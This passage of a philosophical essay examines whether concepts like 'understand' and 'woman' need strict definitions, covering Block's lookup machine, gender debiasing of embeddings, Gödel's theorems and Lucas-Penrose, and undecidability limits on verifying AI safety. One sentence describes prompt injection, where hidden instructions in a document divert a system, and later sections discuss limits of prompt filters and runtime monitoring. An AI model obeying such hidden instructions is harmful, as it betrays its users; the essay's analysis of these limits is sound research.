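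The weights also determine the output for every input, including those nobody has tried, so a researcher who wonders what comes after 1000 can calculate it. Kripke's point about mistakes still applies, however. ARC's network with 10 weights, for example, occasionally gives a wrong answer, and its weights determine the wrong answers as well as the right ones. They don't settle whether the network follows the intended rule imperfectly or some other rule perfectly. People call the wrong answers mistakes because they trained the network for a particular task. ARC could calculate the error rate without settling this, but someone who claims that a network understands a concept needs a standard of correctness from outside the weights.

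Accounts of a mechanism can also be too idealized. Wittgenstein remarks that people use a drawing of a machine to show how its parts will move, and forget that real parts bend, break and melt. The formula for adding angles is idealized in the same way, since it describes a network that works slightly better than the real one.

The same methods help to find out what a researcher means. Two people may both label a feature "errors in code" and agree about a hundred misspelt variable names. But if one means anything that stops a program from running, and the other means anything that makes it do the wrong thing, they will disagree about a program that runs but prints the wrong total. Asking them about that program can reveal more about what they mean than asking about another hundred misspelt names.

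### A machine that looks up every answer

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block raised a well-known objection to judging minds by their abilities. He imagined a machine that converses by typed messages for an hour, as in Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of that length. After each message, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It would reply as sensibly as a person, yet Block thought it no more intelligent than a toaster. If he is right, whether a system is intelligent depends on how it works as well as on what it can do.

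It is easy to build a small table of all 12,769 answers for addition modulo 113. The table would pass every test, but few people would say that it understands addition.

Nobody could build Block's machine. With only 1,000 sensible messages to choose from at each of ten turns, there would be 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ conversations. Storing a million a second would take more than two million times the age of the universe. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued on similar grounds, in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), that a machine of any feasible size could not pass by looking up its answers. This is a good reason to accept success in a long, varied test as evidence of understanding. But it doesn't justify defining understanding as the ability to pass, because a machine that can't be built can still be a counterexample to a definition.

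Another reply is that the table lacks some relevant ability. *A Loosely Wittgensteinian Conception of the Linguistic Understanding of Artificial Neural Networks* counts understanding a language as a form of intelligence, marked by flexibility with new inputs and tasks rather than recitation from memory or shallow shortcuts. Block's machine cannot continue a conversation past an hour, and it never learns anything. But its programmers could have included conversations in which somebody teaches it a new game and it then plays well, so it would seem to have learned within the hour. The table can reproduce any ability that a fixed test can detect, so this reply works only if the relevant ability must extend beyond any such test, or if "learning" implies something about what happens inside the machine.

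One can also credit the ability to the programmers, who worked out all the replies, as Block himself did. That seems right, but to tell whose ability it is, one has to know where the answers came from. The most sensible response is to require that the system not simply retrieve answers that someone else has stored. This modest condition on the mechanism gives up the purest form of the ability account, but in practice it creates little difficulty for researchers, since they can look inside a network and check.

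The same test can apply to researchers' own understanding. Someone who had memorised a network's output for every input could predict its outputs perfectly, but couldn't say what would happen if a certain unit failed. Someone who knew how the unit contributed could work this out.

### Understanding as a travelling concept

Stokhof (2025), in *On Travelling Concepts*, takes Wittgenstein's view of understanding as an ability and applies it to generative AI (systems that produce text or images). A travelling concept is one that people use in many practices, with somewhat different content in each. For example, people expect different things of an explanation when they ask why a friend is angry, discuss an experiment or teach calculus, and none of these uses is the one real concept of explanation. Stokhof is interested in differences that arise from the practical situations in which people use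 a word, whereas family resemblance concerns differences among the things the word covers.

"Understand" varies in this way because it comes in degrees and depends on a comparison. A pupil may understand calculus well for a high-school student but not nearly well enough for an engineer. Stokhof therefore doesn't think "Do these systems understand?" has a yes-or-no answer. He expects people's use of the word to change as they decide what part such systems should play in their lives.

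Stokhof still sets limits on what counts as understanding. His watch reminds him to stand up every hour, even when he is ill and ought to stay in bed. It doesn't understand the situation, because it can't adapt its response to what matters. He also notes that verbal tests for people are usually proxies for wider abilities. If someone can say that Amsterdam is in the Netherlands but can't find either on a map, we wouldn't say they know where Amsterdam is. For a chatbot, the link between the words and the other abilities may be missing. Stokhof concludes that chatbots without bodies can't be said to understand language as people do, and that anyone who still calls it understanding has split the concept in two. He also expects a speaker to be able and willing to justify what they say. The look-up machine would probably not meet his requirement of autonomy, since its programmers chose every reply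 in advance.

Some of his claims about the technology are less convincing. He argues that accuracy is irrelevant to the system, because training on random sentences from a grammar would produce a system with the same structure and function. But nothing in random sentences would lead a network to connect a Greek description of the Golden Gate Bridge with a Korean one. Companies also train their models by scoring the answers, so accuracy can affect the weights. In prompt injection, instructions hidden in a document divert a system from its task. He attributes this to the system's lack of a human kind of consciousness and freedom. But people also obey instructions in fraudulent emails, so the difference may be one of degree.

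His account of the word is more useful, and it applies to researchers as well as to machines. The claim that researchers understand a network is incomplete, like the claim "she is tall", until they say what they understand it well enough to do. ARC's researchers, for example, understood their network with 432 weights well enough to build a better one by hand, but not well enough to calculate its accuracy efficiently.

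## Attempts to define "woman"

"Woman" is the critics' other everyday example of a word that nobody can strictly define. Children learn it early and adults use it every day without a definition, yet every definition philosophers have proposed has met counterexamples or dispute. Defining "woman" has more practical consequences than defining "game", since the definition can affect who may use a changing room or compete in a race. Most of the arguments concern trans women, who were recorded as male at birth and identify or live as women. Some concern intersex people, whose bodies don't fit the typical male or female pattern.

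### Adult human females

Not everyone accepts that strict definition fails here. Byrne (2020), in *Are women adult human females?*, defends the dictionary's answer:

S is a woman if and only if S is an adult human female.

He means this to hold in every possible situation. He doesn't claim the two expressions are synonyms, and he would accept a very good approximation as long as "woman" picks out a biological category. Still, if he is right, the word can be strictly defined, and the critics need a different example.

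The argument Byrne finds most compelling is that English has words for the adult females of species people farm and hunt, such as "doe", "sow", "mare" and "hen", and it would be astounding if people had coined no such word for themselves. "Woman" is the only candidate. He also cites Mitochondrial Eve, the most recent woman from whom all living humans descend through their mothers, who lived more than 100,000 years ago. Nobody knows anything about her opinions or her place in society, yet newspapers call her a woman and nobody objects. Another of his cases is the writer Norah Vincent, who disguised herself as a man for a book and joined a men's bowling team but did not become a man.

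These cases count heavily against any account that requires a woman to occupy a certain social role. They count less against an account that allows several ways of being a woman, because Eve would qualify in one of those ways.

The usual counterexample to Byrne's definition is that trans women are women but not female. Byrne agrees that they are not female but denies that they are women. He objects that philosophers who use the counterexample assume it without argument, and that trans women themselves disagree about it. Some who say they are women also say they are female, and if they are, they are not exceptions to his definition. He adds that friends may punish people for giving the wrong answer, so he prefers cases like Eve, where nobody has a social reason to answer either way. But the cases without social pressure are also the ones on which most accounts agree. The counterexample persuades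 only people who already accept that trans women are women, and Byrne's reply will not persuade them otherwise.

To address intersex people, he imagines a condition in which someone has no sex chromosomes, ovaries or testes but looks female from birth. He agrees that others should treat such a person as a woman, but says that this doesn't make her one, just as some children should be treated as adults but are still children. If her biology does make her a woman, he would accept a slightly longer biological definition. That is a reasonable reply for someone defending a biological category, but a definition that is extended to fit each new case is less strict than it first looked.

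Dembroff (2020), in *Escaping the Natural Attitude About Gender*, criticizes Byrne's assumptions and methods, and points out that his thesis is also a slogan on anti-trans campaigners' billboards. Byrne (2021), in *Gender Muddle*, answers the criticisms and denies that he set out to vindicate a slogan. Mason, in *Women Are Not Adult Human Females*, distinguishes the claim that women are necessarily adult human females from the claim that they are so by definition, and argues that the thesis is false.

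*Trans Women, Cis Women, Alien Women, and Robot Women Are Women* (2023) uses simple counterexamples, the method that most philosophers think refuted the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. It concludes, among other things, that women need not be human. Byrne could include alien women by replacing "human" in his definition with a broader term. Robot women would be harder for him to include because they have no biology, but he could say that calling them women stretches the word, as when people call a statue of a lion a lion.

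### Definitions with a political purpose

In 2000 the philosopher Sally Haslanger asked what it would be useful for "woman" to mean, rather than what it does mean. She defined a woman as someone who is systematically subordinated in some respect, such as economically or legally, and whom people single out for this because of bodily features they take as evidence of a female's role in reproduction. *More and Happier Women* (Coliva, 2024) sets out and criticises this definition.

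Haslanger defines women by their subordination. Women may share this even though their work, dress and customs differ between societies, and it is what feminists want to explain and end. Oddly, the definition implies that a woman whom nobody subordinates is not a woman. Coliva objects that feminists don't need this definition, because they can say that many women, in the ordinary sense, are subordinated, and work to change that.

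Haslanger can accept the odd consequence, because how people already use a word doesn't refute a proposal to use it differently. Byrne agrees that her original proposal doesn't conflict with his thesis, and notes that she made it tentatively and for limited settings. But she later suggested that such definitions reveal what words already mean. If her definition is meant to do that, a woman whom nobody subordinates is a counterexample to it.

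Katharine Jenkins argued in 2016 that Haslanger's definition also leaves out many trans women, because other people don't take them to have female bodies. She kept the idea of women as a social class and added a second, equally important sense based on gender identity. Roughly, a person has a woman's gender identity if she has an internal "map" suited to guiding someone whom society classes as a woman through the realities of that life. Jenkins describes the class first and then defines the identity in terms of it, so her definition is more informative than "a woman is anyone who identifies as a woman", which uses the word to explain itself.

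The proposal is meant for feminist purposes, and the case for it is strong if feminism has to include everyone who lives with these realities, from the inside or the outside. Byrne doubts it could work in practice. Languages everywhere seem to have a word for adult human females, so he expects that if "woman" changed its meaning, people would soon shorten "natal woman" and could use the new word to exclude trans women. Jenkins could reply that it matters which word carries the social standing, and that doctors could use one word while clubs and colleges used the other.

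Another problem with every proposal to change the meaning of "woman" is that a new meaning doesn't answer someone who asks whether she is a woman in the existing sense. The economist Deirdre McCloskey, who transitioned at 53, asked in her memoir whether she was a woman and answered yes. She was writing ordinary English, so her question was whether she was a woman in the sense her readers already used.

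### Context and resemblance

In 2012, Jennifer Saul considered whether the existing meaning of "woman" might vary with context. On this proposal, "S is a woman" is true in a context if S is human and similar enough, by the standards of that context, to most people who have all the biological markers of female sex. A clinic that screens for ovarian cancer and a support group for people who have suffered harassment could apply different standards of similarity without either misusing the word.

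However, someone who denies that a trans woman is a woman also speaks truly by the standards of his own context. Saul saw that this gives the trans woman much less than she is asking for. Byrne adds a case of two sisters, Jazz, whom doctors recorded as male and who identifies as a girl, and Jane, who is a year old and too young to identify as one. In a context where identifying as a girl is the standard, it would therefore be false to say that both sisters are girls.

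Esa Díaz-León replied to Saul's worry in 2016 by arguing that the right standard depends on facts about the situation, including how people ought to treat the person, and not on what the speakers believe. One side in a dispute can therefore be wrong. But people must then settle how they ought to treat trans women, which is usually what they were arguing about, before they can apply the word.

Natalie Stoljar (1995) instead drew on Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblances, proposing that someone is a woman if she has enough of the features in a certain cluster. Coliva (2024), in *Woman*, thinks that even "enough" is too strict. She argues that two games can belong together merely because each shares something with a third, and that the same is true of women. On her view, nobody is less of a woman for lacking the typical features, just as a penguin is no less of a bird for not flying. She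 compares the concept to a tennis club that later admits bridge players and then billiard players, and remains the same club even though its members have less in common. She concludes that people who apply "woman" to trans women are extending the concept they already have, whereas she thinks Haslanger changes the subject.

As with games, resemblance alone could let almost anything count as a woman. Coliva answers that people extend a concept only when they have a practical need to, so they won't start calling teapots women. This is plausible, but it doesn't help where people's needs conflict. Someone who wants the word to track sex and someone who wants it to include trans women will extend it differently, each according to their needs. Coliva acknowledges this by leaving those affected to decide whether the account suits their purposes. Her short January 2026 post, also titled *Woman*, adds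 that widening the concept isn't enough, because people judge quickly by typical examples and may still fail to recognise a trans woman as a woman.

All these philosophers test definitions against cases, so they must be able to apply the word before they define it. Byrne points out that when the definition of knowledge failed, philosophers didn't conclude that nobody knows anything. But philosophers who can all use the word "woman" still disagree about whether it applies to trans women. Their definitions don't settle the disagreement, because each philosopher chooses a definition partly for the answer it gives in that case.

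### What courts decided

Courts have to apply the word "woman" even though philosophers disagree about its definition. Britain's Equality Act 2010, which bans several kinds of discrimination, defines "woman" as "a female of any age". A six-year-old girl is therefore a woman under the Act, but not in ordinary English or on Byrne's definition.

This wording did not prevent a long dispute, which ended with the UK Supreme Court's *For Women Scotland Ltd v The Scottish Ministers* (2025). Trans people in the United Kingdom can obtain a certificate that changes their legal gender "for all purposes", unless other legislation overrides this. The Scottish government argued that a trans woman with a certificate was a woman under the Equality Act, while the campaign group For Women Scotland argued that the Act referred to biological sex. Two Scottish courts agreed with the government, but in April 2025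 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the campaigners. The court used "biological sex" to mean a person's sex at birth, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Supreme Court rules on the definition of 'sex' under the Equality Act* (2025).

The judges argued mainly from what would make the Act workable. Its pregnancy rules protect women. If certificates decided who was a woman, a pregnant trans man with a certificate would legally be a man, and those rules would not cover him. Certificates are also private, so an employer or a hostel couldn't find out which trans people had them. The lower court had suggested that "woman" might have different meanings in different sections, but the Supreme Court rejected this because people who have to obey the Act need one consistent meaning. That is a good reason to give the word a single meaning in a statute, but it is irrelevant to whether the meaning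 shifts with context in conversation.

The ruling left other protections for trans people in place. The Act separately forbids discrimination based on gender reassignment, and a trans woman can still claim sex discrimination if someone treats her worse because they perceive her as a woman.

Roxanne Tickle, a trans woman, won a case in Australia about access to Giggle, an app for women. Queensland had changed her birth certificate to female after surgery, and she joined the app in 2021 by uploading a photograph of her face. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (2026), AI software let her in, and a human reviewer then restricted her access. According to the court's summary, a judge found in 2024 that the company had discriminated against her indirectly. In May 2026 the appeal court went further and found that the company had directly discriminated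 against her twice, first by excluding her because of how she looked in the photograph and then by refusing to readmit her. It doubled her damages to 20,000 Australian dollars.

On 10 September 2026, the High Court declined to hear a further appeal (Watson, 2026, *High Court rejects Sall Grover appeal in long-running gender case*), so the ruling stands. Parliament could still change the law. After the May judgment, GCN reported in *LGBTQ+ community and allies in Australia rally behind trans people* that several bills to amend the Sex Discrimination Act were under consideration.

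The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Australian court applied a ban on discrimination by gender identity, and its summary contains no definition of "woman". Nobody had argued that any of the Act's general exemptions applied. The British court had to interpret "woman" because its case concerned a law setting targets for women on public boards.

A definition chosen for a purpose settles whom a rule covers, which is often all people need to follow it. It doesn't settle what the word means elsewhere or whether the legislators chose well. It may not even settle every case under the rule, since "sex at birth" can be unclear for some intersex people, and a hostel still has to find out somebody's sex. People argued for years about a five-word definition because they disagreed about one of the words. Researchers could easily agree on the wording of a strict definition of "understand"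 and then argue in the same way about what counts as an "explanation".

### A gender direction in word embeddings

Programs can also sort words by gender without a definition. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues studied embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words, which a program had learned from news articles. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. For each of ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man", the researchers subtracted one word's list from the other's. A single direction accounted for most of the differences, and many occupations lay toward its female or male end. The paper's title is an analogy completed using the embeddings.

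This gave the researchers an operational definition. If g is the gender direction, with length 1, and w is the embedding of a word, then

gender component = w · g

corrected embedding = w − (w · g) g.

The researchers set the gender component to exactly zero for words that ought to be neutral, such as names of occupations, and left words like "grandmother" alone. They also had people judge the analogies that the embeddings produced. The share that most judges called stereotyped fell from 19 to 6 per cent after this change.

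Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg ran a different test in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019). They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards "he" and the 500 most towards "she", and had a program sort the corrected embeddings into two groups by similarity alone. The groups matched the original leanings for 92.5 per cent of the words. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words. It correctly predicted the original leanings of about 89 per cent of another 4,000 words, compared with 98 per cent before the correction.

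An invented example with two numbers per word shows how this can happen. Let the first number be the gender component:

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−0.4, 0.7) | (0, 0.7) |
| receptionist | (−0.3, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |
| captain | (0.5, −0.6) | (0, −0.6) |
| engineer | (0.4, −0.7) | (0, −0.7) |

After the correction, no word leans towards "he" or "she", but the second number still separates the first two words from the last two. In the real embeddings, "nurse" was no longer close to openly feminine words but was still close to "receptionist". Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the correction mostly hid the bias. Their test shows that removing the direction left most of the information in place. It can't show that the direction captured everything about gender, because it uses that same direction to decide which way each word had leaned.

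A later method, LEACE, which Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, removes a concept so that no linear probe (a weighted sum of the activations) can detect it better than a guess that ignores the activations. They proved that this holds exactly when the average activations are the same for examples with the concept and examples without it. LEACE makes these averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible.

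The guarantee covers only linear probes. Suppose that texts about women have the activations (1, 1) or (−1, −1) equally often, and texts about men have (1, −1) or (−1, 1) equally often. Both averages are (0, 0), so LEACE has nothing to remove and no weighted sum separates the groups. But multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for every text about a woman and −1 for every text about a man. The later layers of a network aren't linear, so they might use such a pattern. A method that defeated every possible classifier would have to give both groups the same distribution of activations, not just the same average, and would probably destroy much other information. The proof also covers only the examples researchers used to calculate the averages, so a linear probe can detect the concept again if the distribution of texts changes.

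LEACE also needs labelled examples, and someone has to choose the labels. Belrose and colleagues tested it on short professional biographies, whose compilers had labelled each person's gender by whether the text said "she" or "he". None of the philosophers would accept that rule as a definition of "woman", but it was precise enough to calculate the averages. Researchers who labelled the same people differently would remove something slightly different.

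## Gödel's theorems and the limits of formal definition

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved two theorems that limit what formal theories of arithmetic can prove. The limits apply only to theories that meet certain conditions, and they concern proof, not definition. Critics nonetheless cite the theorems as a failure of definition in mathematics, where nobody can blame loose everyday words.

### What the theorems state

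A formal theory has a precise language, a set of axioms and rules for deriving further sentences. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* sets them out, both theorems concern a theory F that meets three conditions:

- F is consistent, which means that it never proves both a sentence and its negation.
- A program could check whether any given sentence is an axiom and whether any given step follows the rules.
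- F contains a small amount of arithmetic with addition and multiplication.

The first theorem states that F's language then contains a sentence that F can neither prove nor disprove. The second, which needs slightly more arithmetic, states that F cannot prove its own consistency.

Each condition is necessary. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so it leaves none undecided. Taking all the true sentences of arithmetic as axioms would give a complete theory, meaning one that proves either each sentence in its language or that sentence's negation, but no program could tell which sentences were axioms. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger showed that arithmetic with only addition is complete, and that a program can work out whether a given sentence or its negation is provable. Alfred Tarski showed the same for the real numbers with both addition and multiplication. Gödel's theorem doesn't apply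 to that theory because its language can't define the set of whole numbers.

Gödel's proof turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers. One way to code a row of symbols is to give each symbol a number and use these numbers as powers of successive primes. The symbols 3, 1 and 2 then become 2³ × 3¹ × 5² = 600, and anyone can recover them by factorising 600. A proof is just a longer row of symbols, so it has a number too, and F can check by calculation whether a given number belongs to a proof of a given sentence. Gödel showed how to build a sentence G for which F proves

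G if and only if no number is the number of a proof of G in F.

F proves only that G and the statement "G is unprovable in F" are either both true or both false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore advises caution about the common description of G as a sentence that says of itself that it is unprovable.

Suppose F proves G. That proof has a number, and F can prove by calculation that the number encodes a proof of G, so F also proves that a proof of G exists. But that statement is equivalent to the negation of G, so F is inconsistent. A consistent F therefore doesn't prove G, and since G is true exactly when F has no proof of it, G is true.

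Now suppose that F proves the negation of G. Then F proves that some number encodes a proof of G, even though it also proves that 0 doesn't, 1 doesn't, and so on for each number. These statements can't all be true, but F can prove them all and still be consistent, so Gödel had to assume slightly more than consistency to rule this case out. J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936 by using a more complicated sentence.

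The second theorem follows because the first half of this argument can be formalized in F, so F proves "if F is consistent, then G". If F also proved its own consistency, it would prove G.

The theorems limit what a given theory such as F can prove, but they don't show that there are truths nobody can ever prove. Anyone can add G to F as a new axiom, although the enlarged theory will have an unprovable sentence of its own. Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, using a principle that the theory can't prove.

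### Proof and definition

Gödel's theorems rely on strict definitions of "axiom", "proof" and "consistent", without which he could not have proved anything about them. A later result shows that people who have a strict definition may still be unable to tell what it applies to. The equation x² + y² = 2 has four solutions in positive or negative whole numbers, while x² + y² = 3 has none, so the second meets the strict definition "an equation with no whole-number solution". Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, Julia Robinson and Yuri Matiyasevich proved, in work completed in 1970, that no general method can decide which polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients meet this definition.

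Tarski's theorem on truth is closer to what the critics need. Let F be a consistent theory with enough arithmetic. Then its language contains no formula Tr for which F proves, for every sentence A,

Tr(number of A) if and only if A.

If it did, the method that produced G would also produce a sentence L for which F proves "L if and only if not Tr(number of L)". Substituting L for A in the line above gives a statement that contradicts this one. The language of arithmetic therefore can't define "true sentence of arithmetic". The richer language of set theory can define arithmetical truth strictly, but it can't define truth in set theory.

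Gödel's first theorem also implies that axioms like Peano's don't fully determine which structure they describe. Since they neither prove nor disprove G, some structure satisfies all of them and makes G false. That structure contains the ordinary whole numbers followed by further, "infinite" ones. Axioms that refer to every possible set of numbers exclude such structures, but no mechanical system of proof can prove everything that follows from those axioms.

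The best argument from these results favors researchers over their critics. Arithmetic is as exact as any subject, yet no checkable list of axioms yields all its truths, and no formula in its own language defines the set of those truths. Mathematicians still went on proving theorems after 1931, and nobody concluded that they didn't know any arithmetic. If even arithmetic can't be completely formalized, it is unreasonable to demand a strict definition of every word before anyone may use it.

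The analogy with Gödel's and Tarski's theorems can't show that "understand" has no strict definition. Gödel and Tarski worked with languages that have an exact grammar, and Tarski derived a contradiction from the assumption that arithmetic truth can be defined in the language of arithmetic. Nobody has derived a contradiction from a definition of "understand". As with "game", people haven't fixed exactly what the word covers.

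### Lucas and Penrose on human understanding

Some philosophers have drawn a bolder conclusion, that human understanding exceeds what any machine can do. In *Minds, machines and Gödel*, Lucas (1961) argued that a machine which produces statements of arithmetic by fixed rules works like a formal theory F. If the machine is consistent, it can't produce its own sentence G, but we can see that G is true, so we are not that machine. Adding G to the machine creates a different machine with a different G. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, Lucas offered a method for refuting each proposed machine in turn, and did not claim that minds are better than machines at everything.

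Putnam gave the standard reply to Lucas's argument. Gödel's theorem shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that too. To assert G itself, a person has to know that F is consistent. If the person is a machine whose reasoning F describes, the second theorem implies that they can't prove F's consistency by their own methods.

Lucas (2003), in *The Gödelian Argument*, answers with a two-part examination. The examiner first asks the machine's proposer whether the machine is consistent. If the proposer can't vouch for its consistency, the machine is not a plausible model of a mind, because an inconsistent machine would assert everything, including that 2 and 2 make 5. If he can, the examiner knows that the machine's G is true, and the machine fails because it can't produce G. But the proposer may have good reason to believe that his machine is consistent without knowing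 that it is, and then the examiner doesn't know that G is true either. If the examiner simply takes the proposer's word that the machine is consistent, a machine could do the same.

Lucas also denies that people are inconsistent machines, on the grounds that they drop a contradiction when they notice it. Putnam (1995), in *Shadows of the mind, by Roger Penrose*, points out that a program can also revise its conclusions. Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to programs that do this.

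Putnam's most interesting reply is that a program matching an ideal mathematician might fill a book as thick as the New York telephone directory. Even if it generated only sound rules, and mathematicians would accept each one, nobody could tell this from reading the program. Lucas replies that other mathematicians and computers could help decipher it. That might work, but researchers already have such help with trained networks and still usually can't prove from the weights that the answers will be right. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, adds that networks don't divide into axioms and rules of inference that a person could check one at a time.

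The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books. The second, published in 1994, contains a version that doesn't require anyone to inspect a program and see that it is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. In Chalmers's summary, it goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that my mathematical reasoning is captured by F.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, so F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the statement "I am F".
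3. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and I have just seen that it is.
4. F′ can't prove its own Gödel sentence. But if I am F, then F′ is exactly what I am now reasoning with.
5. This is a contradiction, so F doesn't capture my reasoning, whatever F is.

Chalmers blames the contradiction on the premise that I know beyond doubt that I am sound. He proves that anyone who is certain of their own soundness, and who can do ordinary arithmetic and reason about their own beliefs, will contradict themselves, whether or not they are a computer. The proof uses a sentence equivalent to "I do not believe this sentence". If I believed it, it would be false and I would be unsound. Since I am sure that I am sound, I conclude that I don't believe it, which makes it true, and so I believe it after all.

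Penrose (1996) answers that reasoners can safely trust themselves about a limited kind of statement, such as that a particular computation never halts. Chalmers's sentence is not of this kind, so it no longer produces a contradiction, and this seems to answer his proof. But Penrose's argument still requires mathematicians to know beyond doubt that they are sound about computations that never halt, and someone who thinks that minds are machines can reject that premise. Mathematicians have been confidently wrong before. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem contained an error that nobody exposed until 1890. Penrose treats such cases as correctable slips that don't affect what mathematicians find "unassailably" true, but a mathematician in 1885 could hardly have distinguished Kempe's proof from an unassailable one.

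Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, lists technical errors in Penrose's account of the theorems. Penrose accepted the corrections, and Feferman agreed that the errors did not by themselves undermine Penrose's conclusion. Feferman himself thought computational models of the mind extremely implausible, but said that Penrose's argument did not strengthen that opinion.

There is now wide agreement that arguments of this type fail. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, agrees with Gödel that the theorems alone don't show that the mind is not a machine. Gödel concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some equations of the kind described above are absolutely unsolvable. He believed the first, but for philosophical reasons that go beyond his theorems.

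### The cost of checking a finite network

Gödel's theorems don't stop researchers from answering questions about a particular trained network. If its inputs have a maximum length and its activations a fixed number of digits, the network computes a finite function, so a table could in principle list every input with its output. Suppose someone wants to know whether any input makes a model reveal a certain password. A program could find out by trying them all. But with inputs of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are

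50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ inputs.

If a billion computers had each tried a billion inputs a second since the Big Bang, they would have tried fewer than 10³⁶ inputs in total.

There are better ways to check a network than trying every input. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero when their sum is negative (off) and otherwise pass the sum along unchanged (on). For any fixed choice of which units are on, the network reduces to linear equations, which a computer can check quickly.

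Suppose a network with one input x outputs ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the claim is that the output never exceeds 1 when x lies between −1 and 1. If x is positive, only the first unit is on and the output is x. If x is negative, only the second is on and the output is −x. Neither exceeds 1, so checking two cases proves the claim for infinitely many inputs. But with 300 units, each on or off, there could be up to 2³⁰⁰ cases to check, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

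*Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, proves that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone given an input that violates the property can confirm the violation quickly by running the network. But no known method always quickly finds such an input or shows that there is none, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

Checking ReLU networks is hard in general because ReLU units can imitate logic gates. For inputs of 0 and 1, ReLU(a + b − 1) equals 1 only when a and b are both 1, while 1 − a swaps 0 and 1. *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (2025) uses small networks like these to replace each step of a computation. A fast method for checking every ReLU network would therefore also be a fast way to tell whether some combination of 0s and 1s makes a logic circuit output 1, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

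NP-completeness describes the worst cases, and many real cases are easier. The program that Katz and colleagues introduced searches for an input that violates the property. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that the program temporarily allows a ReLU unit's input and output not to match, and corrects the mismatches during the search. It considers "on" and "off" separately only for the units where it has to, and often there are few or none. Katz and colleagues tested it on networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones, and it could analyse networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could.

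This kind of checking does require a strict definition of the property being checked, but not of "understand". An engineer can use inequalities to specify that a network must never advise a turn towards a nearby aircraft. Nobody knows how to do the same for the requirement that a language model must never mislead its user, and faster computers wouldn't help.

### Programs that run without a limit

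Other limits don't depend on how fast computers are. Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will halt. Rice's theorem (1953) extends this result to any property that depends only on what a program computes, provided that some programs have the property and others don't.

The proof takes any program M and constructs a new program that first simulates M and then does something harmful. The new program is harmless exactly if M never halts, so anyone who could always recognise harmless programs could solve Turing's halting problem. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) credits Alfonseca and colleagues with applying this construction to AI.

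Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs. It doesn't show that any particular program is impossible to check. For example, a program that prints "hello" and stops is plainly harmless. The theorem also doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as its length.

Rice's theorem also assumes programs with unlimited memory and time. It doesn't apply to a language model whose input is limited to the last 1,000 tokens and which always chooses the same next token after the same text. Even if such a model writes forever, its input must eventually match an earlier one, and from then on its output repeats. Systems that can store notes in an unlimited external memory could in principle carry out any computation, so the theorem does apply to them as a class. Real memories are finite, so in practice researchers are limited by how much computation checking takes.

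Several papers from 2025 and 2026 derive limits on AI safety or interpretability from such theorems, and their conclusions depend heavily on what they leave unlimited. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of highly expressive AI systems infallibly, completely and within a practical time. He assumes a system that can carry out any computation and keeps rewriting its own code. Rice's theorem then rules out a general method for checking what such systems do or whether they will still be safe after their next rewrite.

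Gumbau Mezquita grants that one fixed, finite system can be checked in principle, although the check may take far too long. He cites Melo and colleagues (2025), who therefore propose restricting AI to finite systems that are certain to halt. He replies that a guarantee has to cover whatever finite system the next rewrite produces. This is a good objection to certifying all possible successors in advance, but developers could check each successor before running it and reject any they can't check. They need only find one system that passes, not a method that judges every system correctly. Gumbau Mezquita thinks such restrictions give up generality, but he defines generality as the ability to carry out every computation, with no limit on memory, and people can't do that either.

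*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) applies Rice's theorem to agents that interact with their surroundings. It treats a run that exceeds its resource limit as one that never ends. But a tester who knows the limit can stop the run there and record a failure, which makes the tested property decidable for a finite set of tasks. The property can be undecidable only if the number of tasks or the length of the runs is unlimited.

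*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* allows a checker to abstain, which is closer to how engineers work. A checker that never approves a harmful program must withhold approval from some safe ones. Developers can often accept this, as they do when a cautious reviewer rejects code that would have worked. They can also enforce a rule such as "never delete this file" by monitoring a program while it runs and stopping it at the first forbidden step, even though no advance check can decide for every program whether it would obey the rule.

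Two other papers draw on information theory. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) uses Gregory Chaitin's form of Gödel's theorem to derive limits on how reliably an AI system can block undesirable prompts while processing acceptable ones. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) measures the complexity of a text by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The paper concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every case that complies with a policy once the cases are complex enough.

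These conclusions can't hold for every policy, because a short program can check any message, however complex, for a forbidden word. If prompts have a maximum length, a long enough list could in principle classify them all. A proof that every filter misses some prompt also doesn't show whether it misses one in ten or one in a trillion.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) deals with interpretability more directly. It gives a formula for the complexity of a network that approximates a function of d inputs to within an error δ. The main term is

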